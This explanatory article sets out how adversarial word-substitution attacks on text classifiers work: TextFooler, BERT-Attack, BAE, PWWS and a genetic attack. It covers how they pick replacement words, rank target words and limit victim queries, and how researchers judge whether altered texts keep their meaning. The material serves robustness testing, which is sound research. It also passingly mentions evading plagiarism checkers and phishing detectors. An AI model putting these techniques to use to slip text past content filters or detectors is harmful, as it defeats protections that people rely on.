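# TextFooler, BERT-Attack and BAE: how word-substitution attacks on text classifiers choose their replacement words

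## What is a word-substitution attack, and what can the attacker see?

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of writing, such as positive or negative for a film review, or sports or business for a news item. A word-substitution attack makes the classifier mislabel a text by replacing a few words, ideally with others so close in meaning that people would still give the text its original label. Researchers call the altered text an adversarial example and the classifier under attack the victim model. They use these attacks mainly to test robustness, since a classifier whose label changes when a near-synonym replaces a word has probably not learned the intended task.

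Three such attacks became common points of reference. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler in July 2019. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020), short for "BERT-based Adversarial Examples", and *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) introduced the attacks of the same names in April 2020. TextFooler looks up replacement words in a fixed space of word vectors and then checks them against the sentence, while the other two take them from a language model's predictions for the position being filled. *destroR* (2025), a benchmark for Bangla-language models, still lists TextFooler and BAE as the standard baselines for black-box word substitution.

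A word-substitution attack can change a classifier's prediction by adding a single letter. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the victim classifier labels sentences from Rotten Tomatoes film reviews as positive or negative. It correctly labels "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" as negative. When a stricter variant of TextFooler changes "film" to "films", the label flips to positive, though hardly anyone would read the new sentence as praise.

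Jin and colleagues state the goal as two conditions. Write F for the victim, x for the original text and x_adv for the altered one:

F(x_adv) ≠ F(x) and Sim(x, x_adv) ≥ ε

Sim scores the similarity of two texts between 0 and 1, and the attacker sets the threshold ε. Any change of label satisfies the first condition, so the attack is untargeted; a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label. Garg and Ramakrishnan instead require F(x_adv) to differ from the correct label, which is equivalent when the victim classified the original text correctly.

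Most of the difficulty lies in the second condition. An attacker can change every pixel of an image too slightly for anyone to notice, but every word substitution is visible to the reader. Sim therefore approximates human judgement about meaning, and the attack can preserve meaning only as reliably as Sim matches that judgement.

### Soft-label access

The three attacks are evasion attacks in the terms of the US standards institute NIST (2025): the attacker alters the inputs of a finished model and does not touch its training. All three assume soft-label access. The attacker can submit any text and receives the victim's score for each label, but has no view of the weights, the gradients or the training data. Suppose a review comes back as 0.93 negative and 0.07 positive. If one replacement lowers the 0.93 to 0.71 and another lowers it only to 0.90, the attacker knows which to keep, even though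 the label has not yet changed. (BERT-Attack works with logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and uses them in the same way.)

An attacker with gradient access knows much more. HotFlip, an earlier attack, uses the victim's gradients to estimate how each possible swap would change the error, then picks promising swaps directly. An attacker with hard-label access knows less than one with soft-label access, because they see only the winning label. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) points out that this label is insensitive to small changes. NIST calls the soft-label case "score-based" and the hard-label case "decision-based". *SEP-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds a case in which the attacker doesn't query the victim during the search, but builds the text against substitute models and hopes it will also fool the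 victim.

Soft-label access is realistic where an online service returns confidence scores along with its labels, but real attackers may use simpler methods. NIST cites a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which attackers cropped, masked or blurred images and used no optimisation methods. Success rates for TextFooler and its successors measure how fragile a classifier is under a systematic search, and give little indication of how often attackers carry one out.

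### BERT, word vectors and sentence encoders

In these attacks, BERT serves both as a victim and as a source of replacement words. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained it at Google on English Wikipedia and a corpus of books, about 3.3 billion words in total. The model had to predict a randomly chosen 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) from the text on both sides. A blank marker usually hid the chosen token, but 10% of the time a random token replaced it, and another 10% of the time it stayed unchanged. The result is a masked language model (MLM), which outputs a probability for every token in a vocabulary of about 30,000 at any position in a sentence. For the gap in "She poured the ___ into a cup", it would probably rank "coffee" and "tea" near the top.

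A fine-tuned BERT classifier starts from the same network. Its builders add one output layer and then train the whole network further on labelled examples. The new layer takes the vector that BERT computes for a marker at the front of the text and turns it into one score per label. With two labels and BERT's standard vector of 768 numbers, this layer has 1,536 weights, while the whole model has 110 million. The victim and the model that proposes replacements can therefore start as identical copies, which is why Li and colleagues describe turning BERT against its own fine-tuned versions.

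TextFooler's candidates come from an older tool. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, arranged so that words with similar uses get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the result is 24/25, or 0.96. A value of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. Ordinary word vectors work less well for this purpose because opposites such as "cheap" and "expensive" appear in similar contexts and so end up close together. Counter-fitted vectors are ordinary vectors adjusted to correct for this by pulling synonyms together and pushing antonyms apart.

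A sentence encoder represents a whole text as a vector, as a word vector represents a word. The encoder relevant here, the Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), turns any English text into 512 numbers (Cer, Yang and colleagues, 2018, *Universal Sentence Encoder*). An attacker encodes the original and the altered text, takes the cosine of the two vectors and rejects the replacement if the value falls below ε. This sentence-similarity filter serves in practice as Sim in the formal goal. USE's similarity scores agree well, but far from perfectly, with human ratings. On a standard set of sentence pairs, the correlation was 0.78 for the more accurate version of USE and 0.72 for the faster one, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

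### The four parts of an attack

*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a paper on a software library for running such attacks, divides every attack into four parts: a goal, a source of changes, a set of constraints and a search method. In word substitution, the source of changes supplies the candidate set, the words the attack may try in place of a given word at a given position. The three attacks compare as follows.

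| Part | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any wrong label | Any wrong label | Any wrong label |
| Source of words | Neighbours among counter-fitted vectors | MLM predictions with the original word left visible | MLM predictions for a masked position |
| Main constraints | Word-vector similarity, part of speech, USE score | USE score, cap on the share of words changed, no antonyms in sentiment tasks | USE score, part of speech, no antonyms in sentiment tasks |
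| Search order | Most important word first | Most important word first | Most important word first |

There are usually too many combinations of replacement words to try them all. A ten-word sentence with 50 candidates for each word has 50 to the power of 10 combinations, or nearly 100 quadrillion. All three attacks therefore use a greedy search. They first rank the words by importance, measured by how far the victim model's score for the correct label falls when a word is deleted or masked. Starting with the most important word, they then choose the best replacement for each word in turn, without revisiting earlier choices. The ten-word sentence takes at most about 510 queries, ten to rank the words and 500 to test the candidates.

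Keeping the parts separate also helps avoid crediting an attack's search method for success that came from looser constraints. Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler than for an earlier attack that used a genetic algorithm, a search that keeps and recombines a population of altered texts. Morris and colleagues then ran both search methods under identical constraints, against BERT on film-review sentences. Under TextFooler's constraints, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of texts and TextFooler's greedy search on 91.1%, so TextFooler's earlier advantage had come from looser constraints. The greedy search used 77 queries per text, and the genetic search used 3,226. TextAttack's documentation therefore advises against comparing published attacks as they stand, and the same caution applies to comparisons of synonym lists with language models.

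### Measures and benchmarks

Suppose a test set holds 100 texts and the victim classifies 90 of them correctly. The attacker leaves the ten existing errors alone, works on the other 90 and finds a misclassified version for 72. The attack success rate is 72 out of 90, or 80%. The victim is still right on 18 of the original 100, so its after-attack accuracy is 18%. Either figure follows from the other once the original accuracy is known:

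success rate = 1 − (after-attack accuracy / original accuracy)

TextFooler cut the accuracy of a BERT classifier on film-review sentences from 86.0% to 11.5%, a success rate of 86.6%. After-attack accuracy alone can make an attack look more effective than it is, because a weak classifier has lower accuracy to begin with.

Two further measures are the perturbation rate and the query count. The perturbation rate is the share of a text's words that the attack changed. It was 10% for the sentence about the soundtrack, where one word in ten changed, and averaged 16.7% in the BERT experiment just mentioned, or three to four words in a sentence of 20. The query count is the number of texts the attacker submits to the victim for each text under attack. It averaged 166 in the same experiment, but it grows with text length, and TextFooler's count was 4,403 for fake-news articles of 885 words. A service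 that limits or monitors queries could stop an attack of that size long before it finished.

Most of the figures come from a few public datasets. MR contains single sentences from film reviews. IMDB and Yelp contain longer reviews, which average 215 and 152 words in the TextFooler experiments. AG's News contains short items on four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology. SNLI and MultiNLI test entailment, where the classifier must decide whether a hypothesis follows from a premise, contradicts it or does neither. The BAE paper also reports results for "IMDB" and "Yelp", but its versions contain single sentences averaging 18 and 12 words, with only 100 test texts each, so these results are not comparable with those of the other two papers.

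### What makes an altered text valid

None of these measures assesses the quality of the altered text. Morris and colleagues propose four requirements for it and illustrate them with Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

- **Meaning.** The altered text should mean what the original meant. Changing "summer's" to "winter's" breaks this rule.
- **Grammar.** The change should not introduce errors, as "Shall I compares thee" does.
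- **Overlap.** The two texts should stay close letter by letter, which rules out a version full of stray symbols and digits.
- **Not looking altered.** A reader should have no reason to suspect tampering. "Am I gonna compare thee" keeps the sense but gives itself away, since Shakespeare never used "gonna".

Not every attacker needs all four. Someone trying to get a copied essay past a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar, but someone sharing a pirated document may not need to hide the changes, because its readers may know about them and not mind.

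Jin and colleagues use slightly different criteria. The altered text should be natural and grammatical (fluency), keep the same meaning (semantic preservation), and get the same label from human readers (label preservation). Each can fail without the others. "A man with headphones is motorcycle", one of TextFooler's own failures, is not fluent, though a reader can guess the intended meaning. Changing "the acting is superb" to "the photography is superb" in a review keeps the sentence fluent and positive but changes its claim. In a task that separates modern from early modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

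How much a small shift in meaning matters depends on the task. Replacing "kid" with "girl" would rarely affect the sentiment of a review, but it can change the answer in an entailment task. Jin and colleagues give the example of the premise "a kid with red hat is running", which entails "a kid is running" but not "a girl is running", since the kid may be a boy.

Of the three properties, label preservation bears most directly on the success rate. Garg and Ramakrishnan note that a masked language model may well suggest "bad" as a replacement for "good" in "the food was good". The new sentence is fluent, and a classifier that now labels it negative is correct, but an automatic count that compares the new prediction with the old label would record a successful attack. All three papers therefore also report labels that people gave to a sample of the altered texts. These labels help show whether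 the texts kept their original class, which the success rate does not measure.

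## What is the difference between a fixed synonym list and a sentence-dependent candidate set?

Garg and Ramakrishnan motivate BAE with the sentence "The restaurant service was poor". A synonym list for "poor" may include "broke", which suits a person without money but not a restaurant's service. A method that uses the rest of the sentence is more likely to propose "terrible".

A fixed synonym list and a sentence-dependent candidate set differ in what information determines the proposed words. The proposals can depend on the attacked word alone, C(w), on the surrounding text alone, C(context), or on both, C(w, context). A fixed synonym list has the form C(w), so it stays the same when the word moves to another sentence. A set of the form C(context) stays the same when a different word fills the same position. For example, "The food was good" and "The food was bad" become identical once the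 last word is hidden, so a method that uses only the context must propose the same words for both.

TextFooler's vector-space neighbours depend only on the word being replaced (C(w)). BAE masks that word, so its predictions depend only on the context (C(context)). BERT-Attack leaves the word visible, so its predictions depend on both (C(w, context)). Li and colleagues use the sentence "I like the cat" to explain why they leave the word visible. If "cat" is hidden, "dog" fits just as well, and the input doesn't show which animal the writer meant.

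In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) collected 30 candidates of each kind for words in a news item headed "Second Private Team Sets Launch Date for Human Spaceflight". The table shows some of the candidates for "Private" before any filtering.

| Proposals depend on | Attack | Some candidates for "Private" |
|---|---|---|
| The word alone | TextFooler | personal, confidential, clandestine, secretive, soldier |
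| The context alone | BAE | google, facebook, ukrainian, baltimore, donald |
| The word and the context | BERT-Attack | personal, independent, official, billionaire, public |

"Soldier" comes from the military rank of private, which has nothing to do with the headline. With the word hidden, BERT proposes names that could stand before "Team", but nothing close to "private". With the word visible, the candidates are closer in meaning, though they include the opposite, "public". (Chiang and Lee attribute masking to BERT-Attack and the visible word to BAE, but the two original papers have it the other way round, as does the library code in TextAttack's *Word Swap by BERT-Masked LM*.)

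### Proposing words and filtering them

An attack may reject some of the proposed words after checking them against the sentence. TextFooler proposes up to 50 neighbours of a word without looking at the context, and its candidate set becomes sentence-dependent only when its part-of-speech and sentence-similarity filters remove some of them. In symbols, the final set is

{c in C(w) : c passes the checks in this sentence}

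A filter can only remove words from a list. Suppose the list for "poor" contains "broke" but no word like "terrible". When "poor" means "bad", a perfect filter removes "broke" and leaves the attacker with nothing to try, while an imperfect filter may let "broke" through.

BAE, by contrast, proposes replacements from the context without using the hidden word. It then filters them by comparing the new sentence with the original, which takes the hidden word's meaning into account. All three attacks end up using both the word and its context, but they differ in which one determines the candidates and which one can only eliminate them.

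### WordNet and PWWS

The most traditional source of fixed synonym lists is WordNet, a database of English that groups words into synonym sets, one for each meaning, so a word with several meanings belongs to several sets. According to the WordNet statistics on Ubuntu's manual pages, the database contains 155,287 distinct words and phrases. Most have only one sense, but 46% of the verbs have more than one, and these average 3.57 senses each. A synonym set has fewer than two members on average, so for many senses WordNet lists no synonym.

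Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, built an attack called PWWS on these sets. For each word, PWWS pools the synonyms from all the word's sets into one list, L(w). It tries each synonym in the text and keeps the one that most reduces the victim's score for the correct label:

w* = the w′ in L(w) that maximises P(y | x) − P(y | x′)

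Here y is the correct label, x the original text, and x′ the same text with w′ in place of w.

Names of people, places and organisations get one extra candidate, which is the most frequent name of the same type that never occurs in texts with the correct label. This candidate depends on the text's label as well as on the word. It is a synonym only in a loose sense, since replacing one city with another changes what a news item reports.

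Some PWWS replacements fool the classifier with hardly any change in meaning. In a news item about South Korean uranium experiments, changing "nuclear" to "atomic" changed the label from science and technology to world news. Others are less clear. Changing "funny" to "laughable" in "this movie was funny as hell" turned a positive label negative, but a reader could also take "laughable" as criticism.

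PWWS succeeded on long texts despite its short synonym lists. By testing each synonym against the victim, it reduced one IMDB classifier's accuracy from 86.55% to 5.50% while replacing only 3.81% of the words. When Ren and colleagues picked synonyms at random instead, accuracy fell only to 45.36%, although they replaced 22.01% of the words. Against a similar classifier on AG's News, PWWS reduced accuracy only from 90.56% to 56.72%.

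TextAttack's version of PWWS uses even less information from the sentence. Its synonym routine, *Word Swap by swapping synonyms in WordNet*, takes a single word and returns its one-word synonyms across all senses and parts of speech. The full attack recipe adds only two restrictions, which prevent it from changing very common words such as "the" or changing the same word twice. It does not check meaning or grammar.

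### HowNet and longer lists

In *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019) used HowNet to get longer lists than WordNet could provide. HowNet describes more than 100,000 English and Chinese words using about 2,000 basic units of meaning called sememes, which it assigns to each sense of a word separately. Zang and colleagues let one word replace another if the two have the same part of speech and a sense of one has the same sememes as a sense of the other.

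TextAttack stores the resulting lists in a file and looks them up by word and part of speech. The sentence therefore has a small influence on which list is used, since "book" has one list as a noun and another as a verb. Two noun senses of the same word still share a list.

On IMDB, HowNet supplied an average of 13.92 candidates per word and WordNet 3.55. A third method, which takes neighbours in a vector space and filters them with a language model, supplied 3.44. Zang and colleagues compare the candidates for "pie" in the sentence "She breaks the pie dish and screams out that she is not handicapped". WordNet has no synonym for it. HowNet gives more than 60 words, including "cake", "pizza", "ham" and "popcorn". The vector-space method gives a handful, including "tart", "cake" and "shoemaker". "Shoemaker" presumably appears because "cobbler" can mean either a fruit pie or a person who mends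 shoes.

Zang and colleagues regard many of the HowNet words as appropriate, and most would leave the sentence grammatical. However, "ham" and "pie" have different meanings. HowNet describes so many words with only about 2,000 sememes that two words can have the same sememes because they belong to the same category, even if they aren't synonyms.

The longer lists made attacks more successful. Zang and colleagues ran the same greedy search with all three kinds of list against a BERT classifier on SST-2, a benchmark of film-review sentences. The attack succeeded on 74.8% of texts with HowNet, 64.6% with WordNet and 56.2% with the vector-space method. Length was not the only factor, because the WordNet lists were slightly shorter than the vector-space lists on this dataset but still led to more successful attacks.

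Human labelling showed no clear advantage for any of the lists. In complete attacks on BERT, people gave the altered text its original label in 72.0% of cases with HowNet, 66.5% with WordNet and 74.5% with the vector-space method, compared with 90.0% for unaltered sentences. The differences between the three attacks were not statistically significant, and the attacks also used different search methods.

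### Counter-fitted vectors

TextFooler's lists come from counter-fitted vectors. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, make these by adjusting existing word vectors to reduce a loss function with three terms. Let d(u, w) = 1 − cos(u, w) be the distance between two words' original vectors, and d′(u, w) their distance after the adjustment.

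**Antonym repel:** AR = Σ max(0, δ − d′(u, w)), summed over known antonym pairs.

**Synonym attract:** SA = Σ max(0, d′(u, w) − γ), summed over known synonym pairs.

**Vector space preservation:** VSP = Σ max(0, d′(u, w) − d(u, w)), summed over pairs that were close in the original space.

Cost = k₁ AR + k₂ SA + k₃ VSP

Mrkšić and colleagues set δ to 1, so a pair of antonyms adds to the cost until their vectors are at least at right angles. They set γ to 0, so a pair of synonyms adds to the cost until their vectors point the same way. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.8 have a distance of 0.2, so they add 0.8 to the cost if the words are antonyms and 0.2 if they are synonyms. The third term helps preserve the other information in the original vectors by penalising original neighbours that move apart, but not those that move closer together.

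The three terms had equal weights, and the lexicons supplied 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words. The adjustment took less than two minutes on a laptop. Before it, the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" in one set of vectors included "cheaper" and "inexpensive". Afterwards, the five were "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford".

That is a clear improvement, but "afford" is not a synonym of "expensive", and the new neighbours of "British" included "London" and "BBC". Every word has neighbours, even if it has no synonyms, so a list of the nearest 50 will usually include many words with different meanings. On a standard test of word similarity, the best counter-fitted vectors had a correlation of 0.74 with human ratings, compared with an average of 0.78 for individual annotators. But vectors that rank word pairs well by similarity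 can still give a word neighbours that can't replace it.

### The genetic attack: neighbours plus a language model

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, combined counter-fitted neighbours with a check against the sentence a year before TextFooler. Their genetic attack changes a word as follows:

1. It picks a word at random, favouring words with many close neighbours and skipping common articles and prepositions.
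2. It finds the eight nearest counter-fitted neighbours and discards any beyond a fixed distance.
3. A language model scores the remaining words in the sentence, and the attack keeps the best four.
4. It inserts whichever of these gives the highest victim score for the wrong label that the attacker wants.

The attack keeps 60 altered versions of the text. In each of up to 20 rounds, it combines pairs of versions, favouring those closest to success, and then changes another word in each result.

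The sentence affects the candidate set only in step 3, where the language model can select only from words that the vectors supplied. Morris and colleagues divide the work the same way in their library, where the neighbour lookup generates the changes and the language model is one of the constraints. Li and colleagues object that such an attack still doesn't account for context, because it uses the language model only to test substitutions, and that scoring every attempt takes a lot of computation.

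One successful attack shows both the value and the limits of the language-model filter. It changed "terrible acting, terrible plot, and terrible choice of actors" in a negative IMDB review to "horrific acting, horrific plot, and horrifying choice of actors". The victim classifier then labelled the review positive, although the new words are at least as negative. The attack also changed "the one part I considered slightly funny" to "the one part I regarded slightly funny", which is ungrammatical. "Regarded" is a reasonable synonym for "considered" but doesn't work in this construction, and it still passed the filter.

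The attack succeeded on 97% of the IMDB texts and 70% of the SNLI pairs. Twenty volunteers labelled a sample of 100 altered reviews, and 92.3% of their responses matched the original sentiment. They also compared the altered reviews with the originals on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average rating was 2.23, so they noticed a difference even when the sentiment stayed the same.

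Those results depended on strict limits. Zang and colleagues relaxed the genetic attack's distance and language-model thresholds in tests on BERT and SST-2. Its success rate rose from 66.2% to 83.5%, but the share of successful texts that people still gave the original label fell from 74.5% to 56.5%. An attacker can always get more candidates from a vector space by accepting more distant neighbours, but the substitutions then change the correct label of more texts.

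### The word-sense problem

Even a list of genuine synonyms can include unsuitable replacements when a word has several meanings. Chiang and Lee use a review that reads "I highly recommend it". Here "recommend" means to express a good opinion of something, and WordNet lists one synonym for that sense, "commend". For another sense, to push for something, it lists "urge" and "advocate". PWWS pools all three words, so it may produce "I highly urge it". Only "commend" is a matched-sense synonym, meaning a synonym for the sense the word has in this sentence.

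To measure how often this happens, Chiang and Lee examined 4,140 successful PWWS attacks on a BERT classifier for AG's News. They classified the 26,600 word replacements with software that chose the most likely sense of each original word and looked up the synonyms for that sense. Only 20.2% of the replacements matched that sense, while 75.4% were synonyms for a different sense of the word. Another 3.8% were different forms of the same word, such as a noun in place of a verb, which usually made the sentence ungrammatical.

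The results can be nonsense even when each replacement shares some meaning with the word it replaces. In one news item, "Around the world" became "Around the cosmos", and a scientist who had analysed a politician's blood was now said to have analysed his "lineage". The headline "Company Wins Grant to Study Peptides" became "Company profits yield to bailiwick Peptides".

The 75.4% is probably not an exact error rate. Software that identifies word senses makes mistakes, and WordNet sometimes separates senses so finely that a synonym from the "wrong" set would still be acceptable. The count also covers only the replacements in successful PWWS attacks. PWWS chooses the words that most harm the victim model's prediction, and words that don't fit the sentence may do that more often than good synonyms. On the other hand, the count leaves out poor replacements that match the original word's sense.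 "I highly commend it" has the right meaning, but few reviewers would write it, and Chiang and Lee acknowledge that a correct synonym may not go with the words around it.

Even so, the result is roughly what we would expect from pooling synonyms across senses. If a word has four senses with equally many synonyms for each, a synonym chosen without regard to sense would match the sense in the sentence only a quarter of the time. HowNet lists have the same weakness, because one shared sense is enough to put a word on the list. Counter-fitted vectors have it too, because they give each word a single position for all its senses.

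Chiang and Lee suggest fixing the WordNet method by identifying the word's sense first and using only the synonyms for that sense. This would keep the dictionary but make the candidate set depend on the sentence, without using a language model to generate words. The attacker would also have far fewer candidates. In the review above, the list for "recommend" would shrink from three words to one.

### What fixed lists offer in return

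The first advantage of a fixed list is speed. Looking up a word takes almost no time, and the attacker can prepare the lists once and use them for every text. In practice, though, a fixed list may save little time over a masked language model. BERT-Attack runs its language model only once per text, while TextFooler has to run a sentence encoder to check the words it looks up.

Fixed lists are also easy to reproduce. Mrkšić's code repository provides the counter-fitted vectors as a file, and the means to regenerate them. Anyone who uses the same file, number of neighbours and distance limit gets the same candidates. A published BERT model also gives repeatable predictions, but only for identical text, since a change elsewhere in the sentence can alter a word's candidates.

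The more distinctive advantage of a fixed list is that its candidates are known before any text is attacked. A person can inspect the list for "poor" and delete "broke" so that no future attack using the list swaps one for the other. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) notes that any search method can work with any source of substitutes, so researchers can also run different search methods over the same lists.

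Short lists also limit the number of possible texts. With three candidates for each word, a ten-word sentence has only about a million versions. When the set of versions is known and finite, certified defences can sometimes prove that no permitted combination of substitutions will change the classifier's label.

Researchers still use WordNet lists for related purposes. *Inv-Entropy* (2025), which measures how uncertain a language model is about its answers, creates variations of a question by deleting a keyword or replacing it with a WordNet entry. The replacements include more general and more specific terms as well as synonyms, so the variations don't have to keep exactly the same meaning.

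## How do the attacks decide which words to change first?

TextFooler, BERT-Attack and BAE all start with the most important word, but they calculate importance in slightly different ways.

### Three importance scores

Let F_Y(X) be the victim's probability for the correct label Y on the text X, and let X∖w be the same text without the word w. For BAE, Garg and Ramakrishnan use the fall in that probability as the word importance score:

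I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)

Jin and colleagues use the same formula for TextFooler as long as the victim still predicts Y. If the deletion flips the prediction to another label Z, they add the rise in the score for Z:

I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)]

For BERT-Attack, Li and colleagues put BERT's mask marker in the word's place instead of deleting it. They also use the correct label's logit, o_Y, instead of its probability:

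I(w) = o_Y(X) − o_Y(X with w masked)

One film-review sentence that Jin and colleagues attacked is "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." Suppose the victim classifier scores it 0.95 negative and 0.05 positive (all scores here are invented). Deleting "totally" lowers the negative score to 0.70, so the word has an importance of 0.25 in both TextFooler and BAE. Deleting "contrived" lowers the negative score to 0.40 and raises the positive score to 0.60, which flips the prediction. BAE gives "contrived" an importance of 0.55, the drop in the negative score. TextFooler also adds the 0.55 rise in the positive score, for a total of 1.10.

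With only two labels, TextFooler's extra term never changes the ranking of the words. A deletion that flips the label must take the correct label's score below 0.5, so it lowers that score more than any deletion that leaves the label unchanged.

With more than two labels, BAE and TextFooler can rank words differently. Suppose a news item scores 0.60 for world news, 0.30 for business and 0.05 for each of the other two topics. Deleting one word lowers the world score to 0.35, but world news still leads. Deleting a second word instead lowers the world score to 0.42 and raises business to 0.50. BAE ranks the first word higher, by 0.25 to 0.18. TextFooler ranks the second higher, by 0.38 to 0.25, because it adds the 0.20 rise in the business score when the predicted label changes. Jin and colleagues did not test this extra term separately, so its practical value is unclear.

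Logits are more informative than rounded probabilities when the victim is very confident. If the correct label's logit leads by 10, its probability is 0.99995, and if the lead shrinks to 8, the probability is still 0.9997. Rounding could hide that change. But a score based only on the correct label's logit can miss an important word. Suppose the correct label's logit is 4 and the other label's is −2, and masking a word raises only the other label's logit, to 3. The correct label's probability falls from 0.998 to 0.73, yet the formula gives the word an importance of zero.

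The choice between deleting a word and replacing it with an unknown-word marker seems to matter little. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) compared the two in *Searching for a Search Method* and found them about equally effective.

### The greedy loop

After scoring the words, the attack follows a simple procedure:

1. Rank all the words once, using their scores in the original text.
2. Skip stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "when".
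3. At the highest-ranked position left, try every candidate and query the victim with each version.
4. If a version changes the victim's label, stop.
5. Otherwise, keep the candidate that most lowers the correct label's score and move to the next position.

The attack fails if it reaches the end of the list and the label is still correct. TextFooler skips stop words to protect the grammar, while the BERT-Attack and BAE papers describe a stop-word filter on the proposed replacements. BERT-Attack goes through only a fixed share of the list, from the top, to limit the number of changes. When several candidates would change the label, TextFooler and BAE choose the one that keeps the text closest to the original by USE score, and BERT-Attack takes the first one it finds.

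TextFooler's successful attack on the sentence above replaces "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully". With invented scores again, "engineered" might lower the negative score from 0.95 to 0.80, "fully" might lower it to 0.65, and "circumstances" might lower it to 0.45, ending the attack.

In this example, deleting "contrived" reduced the score to 0.40, but the best replacement reduced it only to 0.80. The importance score measures the effect of removing a word, which can be very different from the effect of replacing it with a near-synonym, so the top-ranked word may have no useful candidates.

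PWWS, the WordNet attack by Ren and colleagues, ranks words by combining each word's importance with how much its best synonym lowers the score. It therefore has to test every synonym of every word before making its first change.

### What the ranking costs

Ranking the words takes one query per word, and testing replacements takes one query per candidate. Candidates that fail TextFooler's filters need no queries, because the attacker can run the filters without the victim model. According to Jin and colleagues, the total number of queries is roughly two to eight times the number of words in the text, and the ratio is lower for longer texts.

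Ranking can take a large share of an attack's queries. TextFooler used 357 queries per AG's News item against BERT, and the items average 43 words, so ranking took about an eighth of the queries. BERT-Attack tests fewer candidates before it succeeds. It used 454 queries per IMDB review and 1,558 per fake-news article. The reviews average 215 words and the articles 885, so ranking took about half of its queries.

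The attacker also has to make all the ranking queries before trying any replacements. This is a problem if the service limits the number of queries. *F-BERT-ATTACK*, a variant in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024), therefore assigns importance at random so that it can try replacements from the first query.

Other methods try to rank words usefully with fewer queries to the victim model. *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* (2022) starts with TextFooler's ranking, then learns from its successful and failed queries which words are worth attacking. *A Strong Baseline for Query Efficient Attacks in a Black Box Setting* (2021) combines attention scores with an estimate of how a word's synonyms would affect the victim, and uses hashing to avoid testing every synonym. *Explain2Attack* (2020) learns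 which words matter from a separate set of texts in a related domain.

Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, go further and score whole substitutions in advance, such as "good" to "wonderful". Against a BERT classifier on IMDB, their attack succeeded on 99.7% of texts and averaged 27 queries. In the same comparison, *Explain2Attack* needed 39 queries and TextFooler 107. TextFooler's count is lower than the number of words in an average IMDB review, so these counts are probably not comparable with those in the original papers.

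The saving also depends on a lot of earlier work. To prepare the list, Enhos and colleagues repeatedly attacked 100 reviews for each of 200 common words. An attacker could do this work on a different model, though. When the researchers collected the substitutions from a similar model, the attack on the victim model still succeeded on 97.7% of texts with 31 queries.

### Random order

To test whether the ranking helps, Jin and colleagues attacked BERT again, this time choosing which words to change at random. The table shows the classifier's accuracy before and after each attack.

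| Dataset | Before attack | TextFooler, ranked words | TextFooler, random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 86.0% | 11.5% | 68.3% |
| AG's News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 80.8% |
| SNLI | 89.4% | 4.0% | 59.2% |

On MR, the success rate fell from 87% to 21%. The differences are large, but Jin and colleagues kept the share of changed words the same in both conditions, so the random attack couldn't make up for poor choices by changing more words, as a real attacker might.

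Li and colleagues tested BERT-Attack on MultiNLI with three word orders, letting the number of changes vary. The classifier's accuracy after the attack was 7.9% when the attack started with the most important words, 20.2% when the order was random and 27.2% when it started with the least important words. The attack changed an average of 8.8%, 12.2% and 15.0% of the words, respectively. Even when it started with the least important words, it fooled the classifier on about two-thirds of the texts originally classified correctly.

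They also report a USE similarity of 0.68 for the ranked attack and 0.60 for the other two. But their main results list 0.55 for what appears to be the same ranked attack, with the same accuracy and share of changed words, so the gain in similarity is doubtful. Garg and Ramakrishnan report no such test for BAE.

Without constraints on the replacements, the order in which words are changed has almost no effect on whether the attack succeeds. Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Search for a Search Method*, attacked BERT on MR and let each attack use any of a word's 50 nearest counter-fitted neighbours. Ranking by deletion succeeded on 99.8% of texts and random order on 99.6%. The ranked attack changed fewer words, 16.4% compared with 20.2%. It also needed fewer queries, 148 compared with 173, even counting those used for ranking.

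Under strict constraints, the ranking no longer saved queries. Berger and colleagues repeated the test with a minimum cosine similarity of 0.9 between the old and new words, along with limits on part of speech and sentence similarity. At that threshold a word has only 0.72 neighbours on average, so even a random search soon tries most of the possible changes. Ranking succeeded on 17.0% of texts using 30 queries, while random order succeeded on 16.8% using fewer than 13.

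The ranking is most useful for long texts with many candidates. When Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT on full-length Yelp reviews with HowNet lists, the attack succeeded on 91.9% of texts with ranking by deletion and 72.3% with random order. On the much shorter SNLI sentences, the figures were 84.8% and 82.6%.

### Words interact

All three attacks compute their rankings on the original text and never update them, so the rankings don't account for how changing one word affects the importance of others. If a review calls a film both "superb" and "wonderful", deleting either word may hardly change the classifier's score, because the other is still there. Both words then get low importance scores, although replacing the pair might flip the label. Also, after the attack changes one word, the next on the list may no longer matter.

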